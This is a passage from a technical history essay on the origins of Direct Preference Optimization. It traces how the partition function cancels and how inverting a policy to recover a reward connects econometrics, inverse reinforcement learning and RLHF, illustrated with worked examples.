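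The most direct treatment of Z for language models came from a line of work at Naver Labs Europe. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues introduced the approach in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). They write the target distribution as P(y)/Z, where P(y) is the original model's probability for a text y times a factor that favors the desired properties. They then train a policy π to match it using an algorithm called distributional policy gradients, which samples texts from the policy and weights each text's effect on the update by P(y)/π(y).

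The same ratios provide an estimate of Z. The average of P(y)/π(y) over texts sampled from the policy equals the sum of P(y) over all texts, which is Z. Go and colleagues keep a running average over every text sampled during training. The estimate improves as the policy learns, because the ratio equals Z for every text once the policy matches the target. In the "amazing" task, they could calculate the true Z from the word's frequency, and their estimates converged to it. Policies trained with the estimates did not differ noticeably from those trained with the true value.

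Korbak and colleagues had also used Z to make the gradient less noisy, by subtracting it from each ratio. With this correction and batches of 256 texts, half of the policy's texts contained "amazing" after about a million samples. Without it, the policy never reached that level at the same batch size.

| Method | What happens to Z | Needs a reward for each answer | Samples new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
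| Reward-weighted regression | the fit normalizes the weights | yes | yes |
| Relative entropy policy search | averaged over samples | yes | yes |
| Advantage-weighted regression | left out | yes | optional |
| PPO with a KL penalty | vanishes from the gradient | yes | yes |
| Distributional policy gradients | running estimate | yes | yes |
| DPO | cancels between two answers | no | no |

Several groups had already trained policies without computing Z exactly, so a practical method did not need its exact value. But all the earlier methods started from a given reward, so they still needed a reward model when the data consisted of human comparisons.

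### Whether researchers gave up on the formula

Korbak and colleagues sound unimpressed by the closed-form optimum. They call it an "emergent" distribution that the reward defines only implicitly, with a β "without a clear meaning", and they prefer targets that a researcher designs explicitly. Z cannot be the reason for this preference, because their own targets have the same kind of normalizing sum.

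Go and colleagues went further and trained models to match the closed-form optimum. Their reward was the log-probability a classifier gave to a text being positive, and they compared four measures of the distance between the policy and the optimum, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They published this in February 2023, three months before DPO, so at least one group already saw a practical use for the formula.

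These researchers did consider it out of reach to sample directly from such a distribution. Go and colleagues wrote that one can use it "to score samples, but not to directly produce them", and they called direct sampling "intractable" when there are prompts. This view was still standard after DPO. In December 2023, *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* described models of this type as having "no general tractable method of sampling".

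That belief is correct, since Z makes it hard to sample text from the optimal policy. But DPO needs only the probabilities of two answers that are already in the data, under a network whose probabilities sum to 1 by construction. A better version of the explanation is that researchers may have applied a true belief about sampling to a problem where it doesn't apply. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have reported making the mistake, and Go and colleagues' remark about scoring suggests that they, at least, knew the difference between scoring and sampling.

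An appendix to their paper is further evidence against Z having been the obstacle. It describes a person choosing among several answers, with probabilities that depend on the rewards as in the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a constant to all the rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so β log Z would have dropped out if they had written the rewards in terms of the optimal policy. Their purpose was to justify using the classifier's log-probability as a reward. Their experiments had known rewards, so they had no reason to combine the two formulas.

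Korbak and colleagues came close to DPO by a different route. At the end of their paper, they suggest studying which distributions training with a KL penalty can reach. It can reach any distribution that gives every text a positive probability, because each such distribution is optimal for its own implicit reward. In DPO's reparameterization, which expresses this result, Z equals 1 for that reward, so a researcher who had asked the question this way would not have met an intractable sum.

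### How the DPO authors present the difficulty

Rafailov and colleagues write that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, for which they cite Korbak and Go, and that this makes the closed-form optimum "hard to utilize in practice". But the algorithms in the cited papers routinely estimate Z, and the papers treat noisy gradients as a bigger problem.

In their December 2023 NeurIPS talk, included in Latent Space's *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023), the DPO authors build the derivation around the same difficulty, presenting log Z as intractable and then showing that it cancels. At the poster session, Archit Sharma told a visitor that the optimal distribution can't be computed but that "this is not gonna matter".

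This is a good way to teach the derivation, since it gives listeners a problem just before solving it. It is weaker evidence about what had held other people back, because the speakers arranged the steps already knowing the answer. In Sharma's less dramatic account of the discovery, they were looking at the equation, Rafailov did a bit of algebra, and they saw they might be able to skip reinforcement learning completely. The paper came together in the three weeks before the conference deadline in mid-May 2023. If Z seemed a serious barrier to them, they seem to have got past it quickly.

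### Why Z does not explain the date

The partition function Z was no easier to compute in 2023 than in 2019, so it could explain the timing of the derivation only if people had come to see it differently.

The best candidate for such a change is Korbak and colleagues' proof. Eleven months before DPO, it set out the closed-form optimum for people who train language models, which Ziegler's paper had only mentioned in passing. Rafailov and colleagues cite the proof, so it may have helped. But their project began with a discussion of weighted regression, where people knew the formula and routinely left out its normalizer, Z. They could easily have known the formula and been untroubled by Z without reading Korbak.

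The history of weighted regression also suggests that Z may have delayed DPO because it was easy to avoid. A researcher who can leave the term out, or estimate it well enough, has little reason to look for a setting in which it cancels exactly. This explanation fits the published work better than the idea that researchers saw Z and gave up, but it is also an inference, and it does no better at explaining why DPO came in 2023. All of these methods start with a given reward and solve for the policy, whereas deriving DPO required starting with the policy and working out what reward it implied.

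## Reading a reward off a policy

RLHF researchers asked which policy is best for a given reward, whereas DPO depends on asking which reward makes a given policy the best one. Answering the second question takes only one line of algebra, because the closed-form equation for the optimal policy can be rearranged to give the reward.

RLHF researchers had little reason to solve the optimal-policy equation for the reward, because they had already fitted a reward to the comparisons and needed the policy. In economics and parts of robotics, researchers observe how people behave and want to know their goals, so they need to infer the reward from the policy. They had published several versions of this inversion before DPO.

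### Hotz and Miller's inversion

In the late 1980s, the economists Hotz and Miller wanted to work out from survey data on contraception how married couples weigh the costs and benefits of having children. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993) treats each couple as making a choice in every period, with sterilization as an irreversible option. The value of an option is its immediate payoff plus the expected payoff of everything that follows.

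The usual way to estimate such a model was to guess the couple's preferences, compute the best decisions by working backward from the last period of life, compare these decisions with the data, and repeat with a new guess. Hotz and Miller call the backward calculation "extremely costly" and say it had deterred researchers from estimating any but the simplest models.

They avoid it by proving that the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible. Anyone who knows how often people choose each option can therefore recover how much more they value one than another. The inverse is especially simple under logit choice, where the random part of each option's appeal follows a standard distribution (type I extreme value). One finds the formula in econirl's *Classical DDC Proof Routes*, the documentation of a software package for such models:

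Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)

Here s is the situation, a and a₀ are two options, and Q is the value of an option. Suppose that 80% of couples with two children stay fertile in a given year and 20% choose sterilization. From these shares alone, an economist can calculate that staying fertile is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386, more to them than sterilization, measured on the scale of the random part.

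When a choice has no later consequences, Q is simply the reward, and the formula differs from DPO's implicit reward only in lacking the reference policy. In the example with answers A, B and C, the optimal probabilities of C and A are 0.421 and 0.263, and their logarithms differ by 0.470. Under the reference policy the logarithms differ by ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.916. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 1.386, the true difference in reward between C and A. An economist in 1993 could have recovered the reward from an RLHF model this way, but no such models existed yet.

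In a follow-up paper, *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, Hotz, Miller and colleagues call this result an "inversion theorem" and use it to build a second estimator.

### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Machine learning researchers call the economists' problem inverse reinforcement learning. The learner sees an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues published an influential version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to model the routes that real drivers prefer and to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

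If nothing happens by chance, their model gives a route τ the probability

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

where r(τ) is the total reward along the route and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all possible routes. This is the closed-form optimum again, with β = 1 and a reference policy that favors no route. Fitting the model means finding the reward that makes the recorded routes as probable as possible. Each change to the reward also changes Z, so the learner has to work out again how a driver with that reward would behave. The economists had the same difficulty before Hotz and Miller.

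DPO's substitution can also be applied to demonstrations of this kind. Labelers write answers to prompts, and we look for the reward that makes their answers most probable under π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Replacing r with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z turns that expression into π, so the loss becomes −log π(y|x). This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of RLHF. For language models, the substitution therefore produces a new method only when the data are comparisons, since with written answers it gives one that everybody already used.

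Nine years later, researchers at Berkeley proved a result about learned rewards that comes very close to the inversion. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against a second network, a discriminator, which tries to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. The discriminator has a prescribed form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

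The discriminator equals σ(f(s,a) − log π(a|s)), so it is a logistic function of a log-ratio, like DPO's predicted preference. Fu and colleagues show that at the end of training the learned reward f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action.

They considered this a drawback because they wanted a reward they could reuse for training in an environment with different physics. A reward made of the expert's log-probabilities is unsuitable for that, because it mostly encourages copying the expert, even where the expert's actions no longer work. So they split f into a reward and a correction that captures the environment's influence. The same property does no harm in DPO, since the developer wants the policy and doesn't plan to train anything else on the reward.

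In June 2021 a group at Stanford and Google turned this redundancy to advantage. Earlier methods had trained a reward and a policy in alternation, which was often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train only the value function Q and derive both of the others from it:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′))

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · (average of V(s′)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

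The sums run over all actions, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If an action has a value of 5 and always leads to a situation worth 4, and γ is 0.9, its reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. For a fixed policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so working with Q alone loses no information.

The change adds fewer than 15 lines of code to existing algorithms. On Atari games, Garg and colleagues report results three to seven times better than earlier imitation methods, with a third of the interaction with the games. They describe Q as implicitly representing both reward and policy, which is nearly how Rafailov and colleagues described a language model two years later. Stefano Ermon is an author of both papers. However, IQ-Learn learns from demonstrations rather than preferences.

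### Inverse preference learning

Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, also at Stanford, developed the version for comparisons in *Inverse Preference Learning*. They posted it on May 24, 2023, and the DPO paper followed on May 29. They build directly on IQ-Learn and thank two of its authors.

Their data are pairs of short recordings of simulated robots, with the better one in each pair labeled. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a recording depends on the sum of the rewards along it. Instead of training a reward model, they replace each reward with Q(s,a) − γ · (average of V(s′)) and train Q on the comparisons. Their objective includes a KL penalty for departing from the policy that produced the recordings.

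They tested the method on eight sets of recordings, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. It matched or beat their own version of the two-stage procedure on six of the eight, with about a fifth fewer parameters. They write that reward models for language are massive, so a method without one should be more attractive there, and they name RLHF for language as future work.

In an appendix they added after the DPO paper came out, Hejna and Sadigh conclude that DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning. If each of the two recordings is a single decision and both start from the same situation, no later situation enters the formula, so the reward equals Q. Writing Q in terms of the optimal policy then gives the DPO loss.

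This is mathematically correct, but it makes the May 24 algorithm look closer to DPO than it was. That algorithm computes the reward from a value function, whereas DPO computes it from the policy. If a developer had applied the algorithm to a chatbot and treated each answer as one decision, the reward would have equaled Q, so training Q on comparisons would have amounted to training a reward model. The developer would then have had to fit V, and after that a policy, by weighting each recorded answer by exp((Q − V)/α), where α corresponds to β. This is weighted regression, which avoids PPO but keeps the separate stages. Writing Q as a log-ratio of policies merges those stages, but that step appears only in the appendix.

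### A near miss in 2016

We can't learn much about the years after 2019 from inverse preference learning, because it came too late. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann at the Technical University of Darmstadt, is a better test. It was published in March 2016, three and a half years before Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, and its algorithm combined pairwise comparisons, a logistic function of reward differences and a closed-form policy update.

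In each cycle, the algorithm estimates a reward (called a utility in the paper) from the comparisons so far, improves the policy, runs the new policy ten times, and collects one more comparison.

For the first step, let d be the estimated reward of the preferred recording minus that of the other. One part of their likelihood for a comparison is

1 / (1 + exp(−m · d))

which is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable steepness m. The other part only checks whether d is positive. With 25 comparisons the logistic part has a weight of 1/25 and the check has the rest, because Wirth and colleagues wanted satisfying one more comparison always to count for more than widening a gap.

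From the reward they estimate Q, and from Q they compute the new policy. This part adapts relative entropy policy search, which limits how far each update may move:

π(a|s) ∝ q(a|s) · exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/η )

Here q is the policy before the update, V(s) is a baseline that depends only on the situation, and η follows from the limit on divergence. The last step is to fit a policy to the recorded actions, weighting each by the exponential.

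Everything runs from comparisons to reward, from reward to Q, and from Q to policy. To see how little is missing, take the logarithm of the update and solve it for Q:

Q(s,a) = η log( π(a|s)/q(a|s) ) + (a term that depends only on s)

If a recording consists of a single decision, Q is its reward. When the difference between two such rewards is put into the logistic function, with m = 1, the term that depends only on s cancels, leaving the DPO loss with q as the reference policy and η as β. The term cancels because both recordings start from the same situation, which Wirth and colleagues already assume, but they never rewrite the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy.

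The substitution is harder for recordings of many steps, because Q then includes the rewards of later steps. In the paper's algorithm, those are the rewards the old policy would earn if it continued, and the reference policy changes in every cycle. A reader in 2016 who rearranged the update would have found DPO for one-step problems, but would have needed more work to apply it to the paper's robots.

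Oddly, Wirth and colleagues begin with an objective that has no reward in it at all. They look for the policy that maximizes

Σ [ P(preferred recording) − P(other recording) ]

where P is the probability that the policy produces the recording. So they had considered learning a policy directly from comparisons. But nothing in this formula holds the policy near a reference. If people choose C over A four times in five, the policy that maximizes it always answers C. Wirth and colleagues remark that the policy must also explore, and they turn to estimating a reward.

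At swinging up a two-link pendulum, the method outperformed an earlier one by two of the same authors, with a median score of −211.3 after 15 cycles against −385.2. It also beat a rival method on a small grid world. In all four tasks, a program computed the preferences from the true reward, so no human judges were involved.

Their timings suggest why nobody on the team tried to get rid of the reward, since removing it would have saved them almost no time or trouble. The reward was a weighted sum of features, and in its simplest version a standard solver found the weights in less than a tenth of a second. Most of the computing time went into fitting the policy. The algorithm also used the reward to pick which recordings to show next. The policy update was already a weighted fit, with none of the trouble that PPO later caused.

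Unfamiliarity with inverse problems can't explain the delay. Wirth and colleagues adapted their first step from a well-known algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning and named it accordingly. The following year, all three wrote *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) with Riad Akrour. It sorts algorithms by what they learn from comparisons: a policy, a model of the preferences, or a utility function from which they then derive a policy. DPO belongs to both the first and third categories, since its network is both a policy and a utility function. The survey also has a separate section on inverse reinforcement learning as a related problem, where "the goal is not to find a policy" but a reward.

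Neumann also helped write *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of learning from demonstrations that includes a section on how maximum-entropy methods relate to economics. So at least one person who wrote the 2016 paper was in contact with nearly all the relevant literature.

### Whether the inversion was the missing step

The 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues is good evidence that the inversion was the missing step. It had the other parts, and for one-step problems a single substitution turns its formulas into DPO's loss. The methods of early 2023 are further evidence. An and colleagues dropped the reward model, but without the inversion they had to choose a score for behavior by judgment, and they chose a distance. RRHF used an average log-probability, also chosen by judgment. The inversion determines which score to use, because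 only the log-ratio to the reference policy matches the RLHF objective.

The inversion from policy to reward was known long before 2023. Economists had used it since 1993, and by 2021 it was part of a practical method for training neural networks.

| Work | Learns from | How it obtains the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hotz and Miller, 1993 | observed choices | from choice frequencies |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | demonstrations | by search |
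| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | comparisons | by fitting it separately |
| Fu and colleagues, 2017 | demonstrations | from a discriminator |
| Garg and colleagues, 2021 | demonstrations | from a value function |
| Hejna and Sadigh, May 24, 2023 | comparisons | from a value function |
| Rafailov and colleagues, May 29, 2023 | comparisons | from the policy |

The earlier versions were developed for econometrics or imitation, where nobody was trying to avoid running PPO on a language model, but the motives were similar. Hotz and Miller wanted to avoid solving a decision problem repeatedly, and Garg and colleagues wanted to avoid an unstable training procedure. People who found PPO slow and unstable should have recognized both complaints.

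The difference is more about when the computationally demanding optimization happens. With observed choices or demonstrations, checking how well a reward fits the data requires working out how someone with that reward would behave, so the optimization has to be repeated or updated for every candidate reward. The inversion removes that inner loop. In RLHF, a reward can be checked directly against the comparisons, so fitting it is a simple classification problem that doesn't involve a policy, and PPO comes afterward. Someone who knew the inversion as a way to remove an inner loop would have found none in RLHF. Nobody seems to have reported thinking this, but it would explain how researchers could know the inversion well and see no use for it here.

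The inversion explains the date better than the partition function does, because work on the inversion advanced between 2019 and 2023. IQ-Learn made the idea practical for neural networks in 2021, and inverse preference learning grew out of it within two years. This helps explain why people with a background in control were ready to apply the inversion to comparisons in 2023. It explains less well why OpenAI's researchers hadn't done so earlier, since they could have rearranged a formula from their own paper without IQ-Learn or the economics literature.

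## Why comparing two answers to one prompt removes the unknown term

DPO's data are comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so it can subtract one answer's reward from the other's. This removes β log Z(x), the term that nobody can compute exactly. Another possible explanation for the delay, then, is that DPO had to wait until people trained models on pairwise data.

Comparing two answers removes the unknown term only if both respond to the same prompt, and some of the best-known early work on human feedback did not meet that condition. Contrary to the explanation, comparisons aren't necessary, because several other methods remove the term without them.

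### What comparisons cannot detect

Suppose labelers rank answers A, B and C instead of comparing two of them. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best of three answers and then the better of the remaining two. The chance of picking an answer is proportional to exp(r), which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, so

P(C first, B second, A third) = 4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 8/21 ≈ 0.38

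DPO's implicit rewards are all lower than the true ones by log Z, which divides the three exponentials by 1.9. That factor cancels in each fraction, so the ranking still has a probability of 8/21. Any other term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way.

Researchers knew about this property long before DPO and mostly considered it a defect. Rafailov and colleagues call it "a well-known under-specification issue". In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons did not determine their overall level. Anyone who fitted a reward model had to deal with the property that makes Z cancel, but had no use for it because their loss contained no Z.

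The cancellation doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model either. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that model with two others, from 1967 and 1970, that allow ties. In the 1967 model, by Rao and Kupper, a labeler who can't perceive a small difference declares a tie. If equally good answers tie half the time, a labeler comparing C with A picks C with probability 0.57, declares a tie with probability 0.35 and picks A with probability 0.08. All three probabilities depend only on the reward difference, so log Z drops out again.

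Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at DeepMind dropped the Bradley–Terry model altogether in October 2023. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss

L = ( log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ has the role of β. They wanted to fix a problem that arises when labelers always prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can explain such unanimity only with an infinite reward gap, so the DPO loss keeps falling as A's probability goes to zero, however large β is. IPO aims for a fixed gap instead. It still needs two answers to the same prompt, because it removes log Z by the same subtraction.

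If a labeler could reply "both are bad", log Z would remain in the formula, because that reply depends on how good each answer is as well as on the difference between them.

### Why both answers need the same prompt

Suppose a second prompt has two answers, D and E, each with a reference probability of 0.5. Their rewards are ln 4 and ln 6, so this prompt's partition function is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. C, an answer to the first prompt, has the same reward as D, so a labeler comparing the two should choose each half the time.

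With β = 1, the implicit rewards are ln 4 − ln 1.9 = 0.744 for C and ln 4 − ln 5 = −0.223 for D. The two partition functions are different, so subtracting leaves a remainder:

r(C) − r(D) = 0.744 − (−0.223) + log(1.9/5) = 0.967 − 0.967 = 0

DPO leaves out the term log(1.9/5), which is about −0.97. Without it, the optimal policy predicts that the labeler prefers C 72% of the time. Training on such comparisons would move the policy away from the optimum until the prediction fell to 50%.

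The condition is easy to miss with chatbots, since hardly anyone asks labelers whether a good answer to one question beats a good answer to another. But in control tasks, comparisons between different starting points were normal. In 2017, contractors working for Christiano and colleagues compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The clips generally began from different states, because the method did not assume that the system could be reset to a chosen state. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. They told contractors judging Atari games to consider only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the player had got into its situation, even if one player had more lives left.

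For tasks with many steps, the value function V(s) takes over the role of β log Z(x). It is the total reward that the best policy can expect from situation s onward, minus the KL penalty. If nothing happens by chance and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each step satisfies

r(s,a) = β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the next situation. When we add up the steps of a clip, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

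total reward = Σ β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(start) − V(end)

Two clips from different moments of a game have different starts and different ends, which leaves four unknown values in the comparison.

These values can reverse the ranking of two clips. For example, a player might score 1 point in one clip while its position worsens from a value of 10 to 7, and score nothing in another while its position stays at 3. A labeler who counts points will tend to prefer the first clip. But the sum of log-ratios under the optimal policy is 1 − 10 + 7 = −2 for the first clip and 0 − 3 + 3 = 0 for the second. A loss that used only these sums would penalize the optimal policy for ranking the second clip above the first.

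So applying DPO's substitution to the 2017 comparisons would not have produced a usable loss. Christiano and colleagues contrast their method with a 2012 method by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, which assumed that the experimenter could reset the system to any state, so both clips could start from the same one. But the theory of learning from preferences did not require a shared start. For example, *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) draws the starting state of each episode at random, so the two recordings in a comparison may begin in different states.

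### How later methods handle many steps

Language models also take many steps, since they write one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that DPO remains valid when each token counts as a separate action. Both answers start from the same prompt, so they have the same starting value, V(start). Each ends with an end-of-text token, after which there is no more reward, so the final value is zero. Only V(start) is left, and it cancels when the two answers are compared, just as β log Z(x) does in the original derivation. They describe the shared prompt and the end-of-text token as typical of earlier work and cite the OpenAI papers on GPT-2 and on summarization.

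For clips of robots, the solution was to change the assumption about how people choose. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best behavior available from the same situations. The paper's example is a task that gives a reward only at a goal. Two clips that don't reach the goal have the same total reward, even if one moves toward the goal and the other moves away. Most people would prefer the first, which also has lower regret.

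Regret already takes into account where a clip starts and ends. In the game example, the player in the first clip falls 2 short, while the player in the second clip falls short by nothing, so a labeler who judges by regret prefers the second. These are also the sums of log-ratios that caused the problem for a labeler who counts points. Under the regret model nothing has to cancel, and the loss is

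L = −log σ( α Σ log π(a|s) for the preferred clip − α Σ log π(a|s) for the other )

where α corresponds to β and the basic version has no reference policy. If each clip is a single decision, both clips start from the same situation and a reference policy is added, the result is DPO.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, it beat earlier methods on five of the six when the policy received the robot's state as numbers. When it learned from images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as a method with a separate reward model and had less than a quarter of the parameters. However, a program generated the preferences from the regret model itself, so the tests couldn't show whether people judge that way.

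A smaller test used real human comparisons on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. The method clearly beat its rivals on one dataset and clearly lost to them on another, which Hejna and colleagues suspect was labeled by a single person following preset rules. The regret model solves the mathematical problem of different starting states, but the evidence that it describes human judgments is mixed.

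### Removing the term without human comparisons

Z can also be dealt with without pairs, so a lack of pairs need not have left anyone stuck. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called path consistency learning, which learns the term from single recordings. The method dates from February 2017, four months before the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

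They start from the fact that exp(V(s)/τ) is the normalizing sum of the optimal policy, where τ is the weight on a bonus for varied behavior. Rearranging the formula for that policy gives an equation that must hold at every step:

V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)

The algorithm trains one network for π and another for V by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation along recorded paths. If the equation holds everywhere, π is the optimal policy and V is the correct value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a follow-up, Trust-PCL, that uses relative entropy (KL divergence).

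If we adapt this to a single answer from a chatbot, with a reference policy and no later steps, the equation becomes

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + V(x)

This is DPO's reparameterization, with V(x) in place of β log Z(x). In the example, the equation holds for all three answers when the policy is optimal and V is 0.642. A network can learn V from scored answers, without summing over all answers. Nachum and colleagues also describe a version where one network provides both the policy and the values. So in 2017 the reward could already be written as a log-probability plus a normalizing term, but nobody inserted that expression into a model of human choice.

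Another approach removes the unknown term by using variance. It comes from variational inference, where researchers approximate a distribution whose normalizing constant they can't compute. In *VarGrad* (2020), Richter, Boustati and colleagues minimize the variance of the log-ratio between the approximation and the target. Changing the normalizing constant shifts every log-ratio by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so they can omit the constant.

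The same loss works for RLHF. For the optimal policy, r − β log(π/π_ref) equals β log Z for every answer to a prompt, so its variance across those answers is zero. In the example, an untrained policy gives values of 0, 0.693 and 1.386, with a variance of about 0.29 under the reference probabilities. The optimal policy gives 0.642 for all three answers. Minimizing the variance therefore leads to the optimal policy without requiring the value of β log Z.

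With only two answers per prompt, the variance is proportional to the squared difference between their values. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train on such a difference:

L = ( β log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x) ) − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )²

Here π_t is the policy from the previous round. REBEL needs two answers to the same prompt, but a reward function scores each answer, so no human has to compare them. After each round, the new policy replaces π_t and generates new answers. Gao and colleagues report that REBEL outperformed PPO and DPO on summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They credit the DPO paper for the idea of solving for the reward. Researchers could have used the subtraction years earlier, as the variance loss of 2020 shows.

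Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in February 2024, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It compares the implicit reward with a reference point based on the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. To see why this helps with Z, consider the optimal policy. Its average implicit reward equals β times that divergence, and like every implicit reward this average is too low by β log Z. When we subtract the average from an answer's implicit reward, the unknown term cancels:

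implicit reward − average implicit reward = r(x,y) − average reward

For answer C, this is 0.744 − 0.161 = 0.583, the same as 1.386 − 0.803. In effect, KTO compares an answer with the policy's average answer. In practice, it uses a rough estimate of the reference point for a whole batch of prompts, so the cancellation is approximate.

| Method | Year | Label | Two answers to one prompt? | What happens to the unknown term |
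|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path consistency learning | 2017 | a score | no | a network learns it |
| Log-variance loss | 2020 | a score | two or more | it has zero variance |
| DPO | 2023 | a preference | yes | it cancels |
| IPO | 2023 | a preference | yes | it cancels |
| KTO | 2024 | good or bad | no | an average roughly cancels it |
| REBEL | 2024 | a score | yes | it cancels |

The methods that need scores would have replaced PPO, but a developer would still have needed a reward model to supply the scores. The main advantage of pairwise data is that labelers already produced comparisons, and the subtraction let DPO train on them directly, without a reward model. Simple ratings would also have worked, as KTO shows, but they require an approximation.

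### The same method in statistics

Statisticians had been removing unknown terms by comparing cases within a group since at least 1972. In that year David Cox published a method for studying how long patients survive. Each patient's risk of dying at time t is an unknown function h(t), shared by all patients, multiplied by exp(s), where s is a score based on facts such as age and treatment. Cox considered each moment at which a patient died and asked how likely it was that this patient, out of all those still alive, would be the one:

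P(patient i) = h(t) exp(s_i) / Σ h(t) exp(s_j) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

The function h(t) cancels because all the patients are compared at the same time, just as Z(x) cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The formula is also the same as one step of the Plackett–Luce model. Three patients whose risks are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 die in that order with probability 8/21, which is also the probability for the ranking of C, B and A.

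In 1980 the economist Gary Chamberlain applied the idea to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person has a job in a given year. Some people are more likely than others to have a job for reasons the data don't record. With two years of data, he kept only the people who had a job in exactly one year and modeled which year it was. Each person's unknown tendency affects both years equally, so it drops out.

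Chamberlain's method could even have produced the DPO loss from ratings. Suppose users give answer C a thumbs-up with probability 0.8 and answer A with probability 0.5, so the odds are 4 and 1. The method keeps only the cases where exactly one of the two gets a thumbs-up. C gets it in 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of all cases, and A in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. C therefore wins 80% of the cases kept, as in a direct comparison. That share stays the same if users are more generous with some prompts than others, as long as the generosity multiplies the odds for both answers equally. Substituting the implicit rewards then gives the DPO loss.

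The cancellation was a standard technique in other fields, and many machine learning researchers must have met it in a statistics course. But Cox and Chamberlain had an unwanted term in their models from the beginning and were looking for a way to remove it. The loss for an RLHF reward model has no such term until someone writes the reward in terms of the policy, which introduces Z(x).

### What pairwise data can explain about the delay

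Language-model comparisons used answers to the same prompt from the start. In September 2019, OpenAI's labelers were choosing among four continuations of the same text, and its 2020 summarization data consist of pairs of summaries of the same post. If someone had written the reward in terms of the policy at either point, the unknown term would have canceled in the next step. The delay also begins in September 2019, so a lack of suitable data can't explain any of it.

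Pairwise data help explain why nobody derived DPO from the robot and Atari experiments of 2017, which supports starting the count in 2019. They may also have had a smaller effect later. Researchers in control knew the most about inferring rewards from policies, but many of them worked with clips that began in different situations. For such clips, the substitution does not remove the value functions, as in Hejna and Sadigh's method of May 2023. Someone used to this kind of data could easily have expected the same complication with language models, even though the comparisons there were simpler.

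## Whether control and language researchers were too far apart

DPO applies a formula from control theory to comparisons of texts, so another possible explanation for the delay is that control researchers and language researchers rarely read each other's work. Control researchers, who had no chatbots to train, knew this closed-form optimum and how to recover a reward from a policy. Language researchers had the comparisons and were having trouble with PPO, but they didn't know the formula.

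If DPO was delayed because control and language researchers were too far apart, language papers from before 2023 should not contain the exponential formula, and DPO should have come from a team with members from both fields. Any earlier mixed team working on the same problem should also have had a good chance of finding it.

### The team that found it

Of the DPO paper's three supervisors, Chelsea Finn works in robot learning, Stefano Ermon in probabilistic modeling, and Christopher Manning in natural language processing. Rafailov and Sharma had mostly worked on reinforcement learning for robots. Mitchell, a student of both Finn and Manning, had worked on correcting facts that language models get wrong.

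Ideas from both fields came up early in the project. According to the contributions statement of Rafailov and colleagues, Sharma's initial analysis connected DPO with weighted regression, which comes from robot control, and with unlikelihood training, a 2019 method for lowering the probability of unwanted text. Rafailov's proposal to score a text token by token also drew on both fields, since control researchers often give each step its own reward and a language model's steps are tokens. Mitchell wrote the first implementation. For the closed-form optimum, the paper cites two works on control and two on language models.

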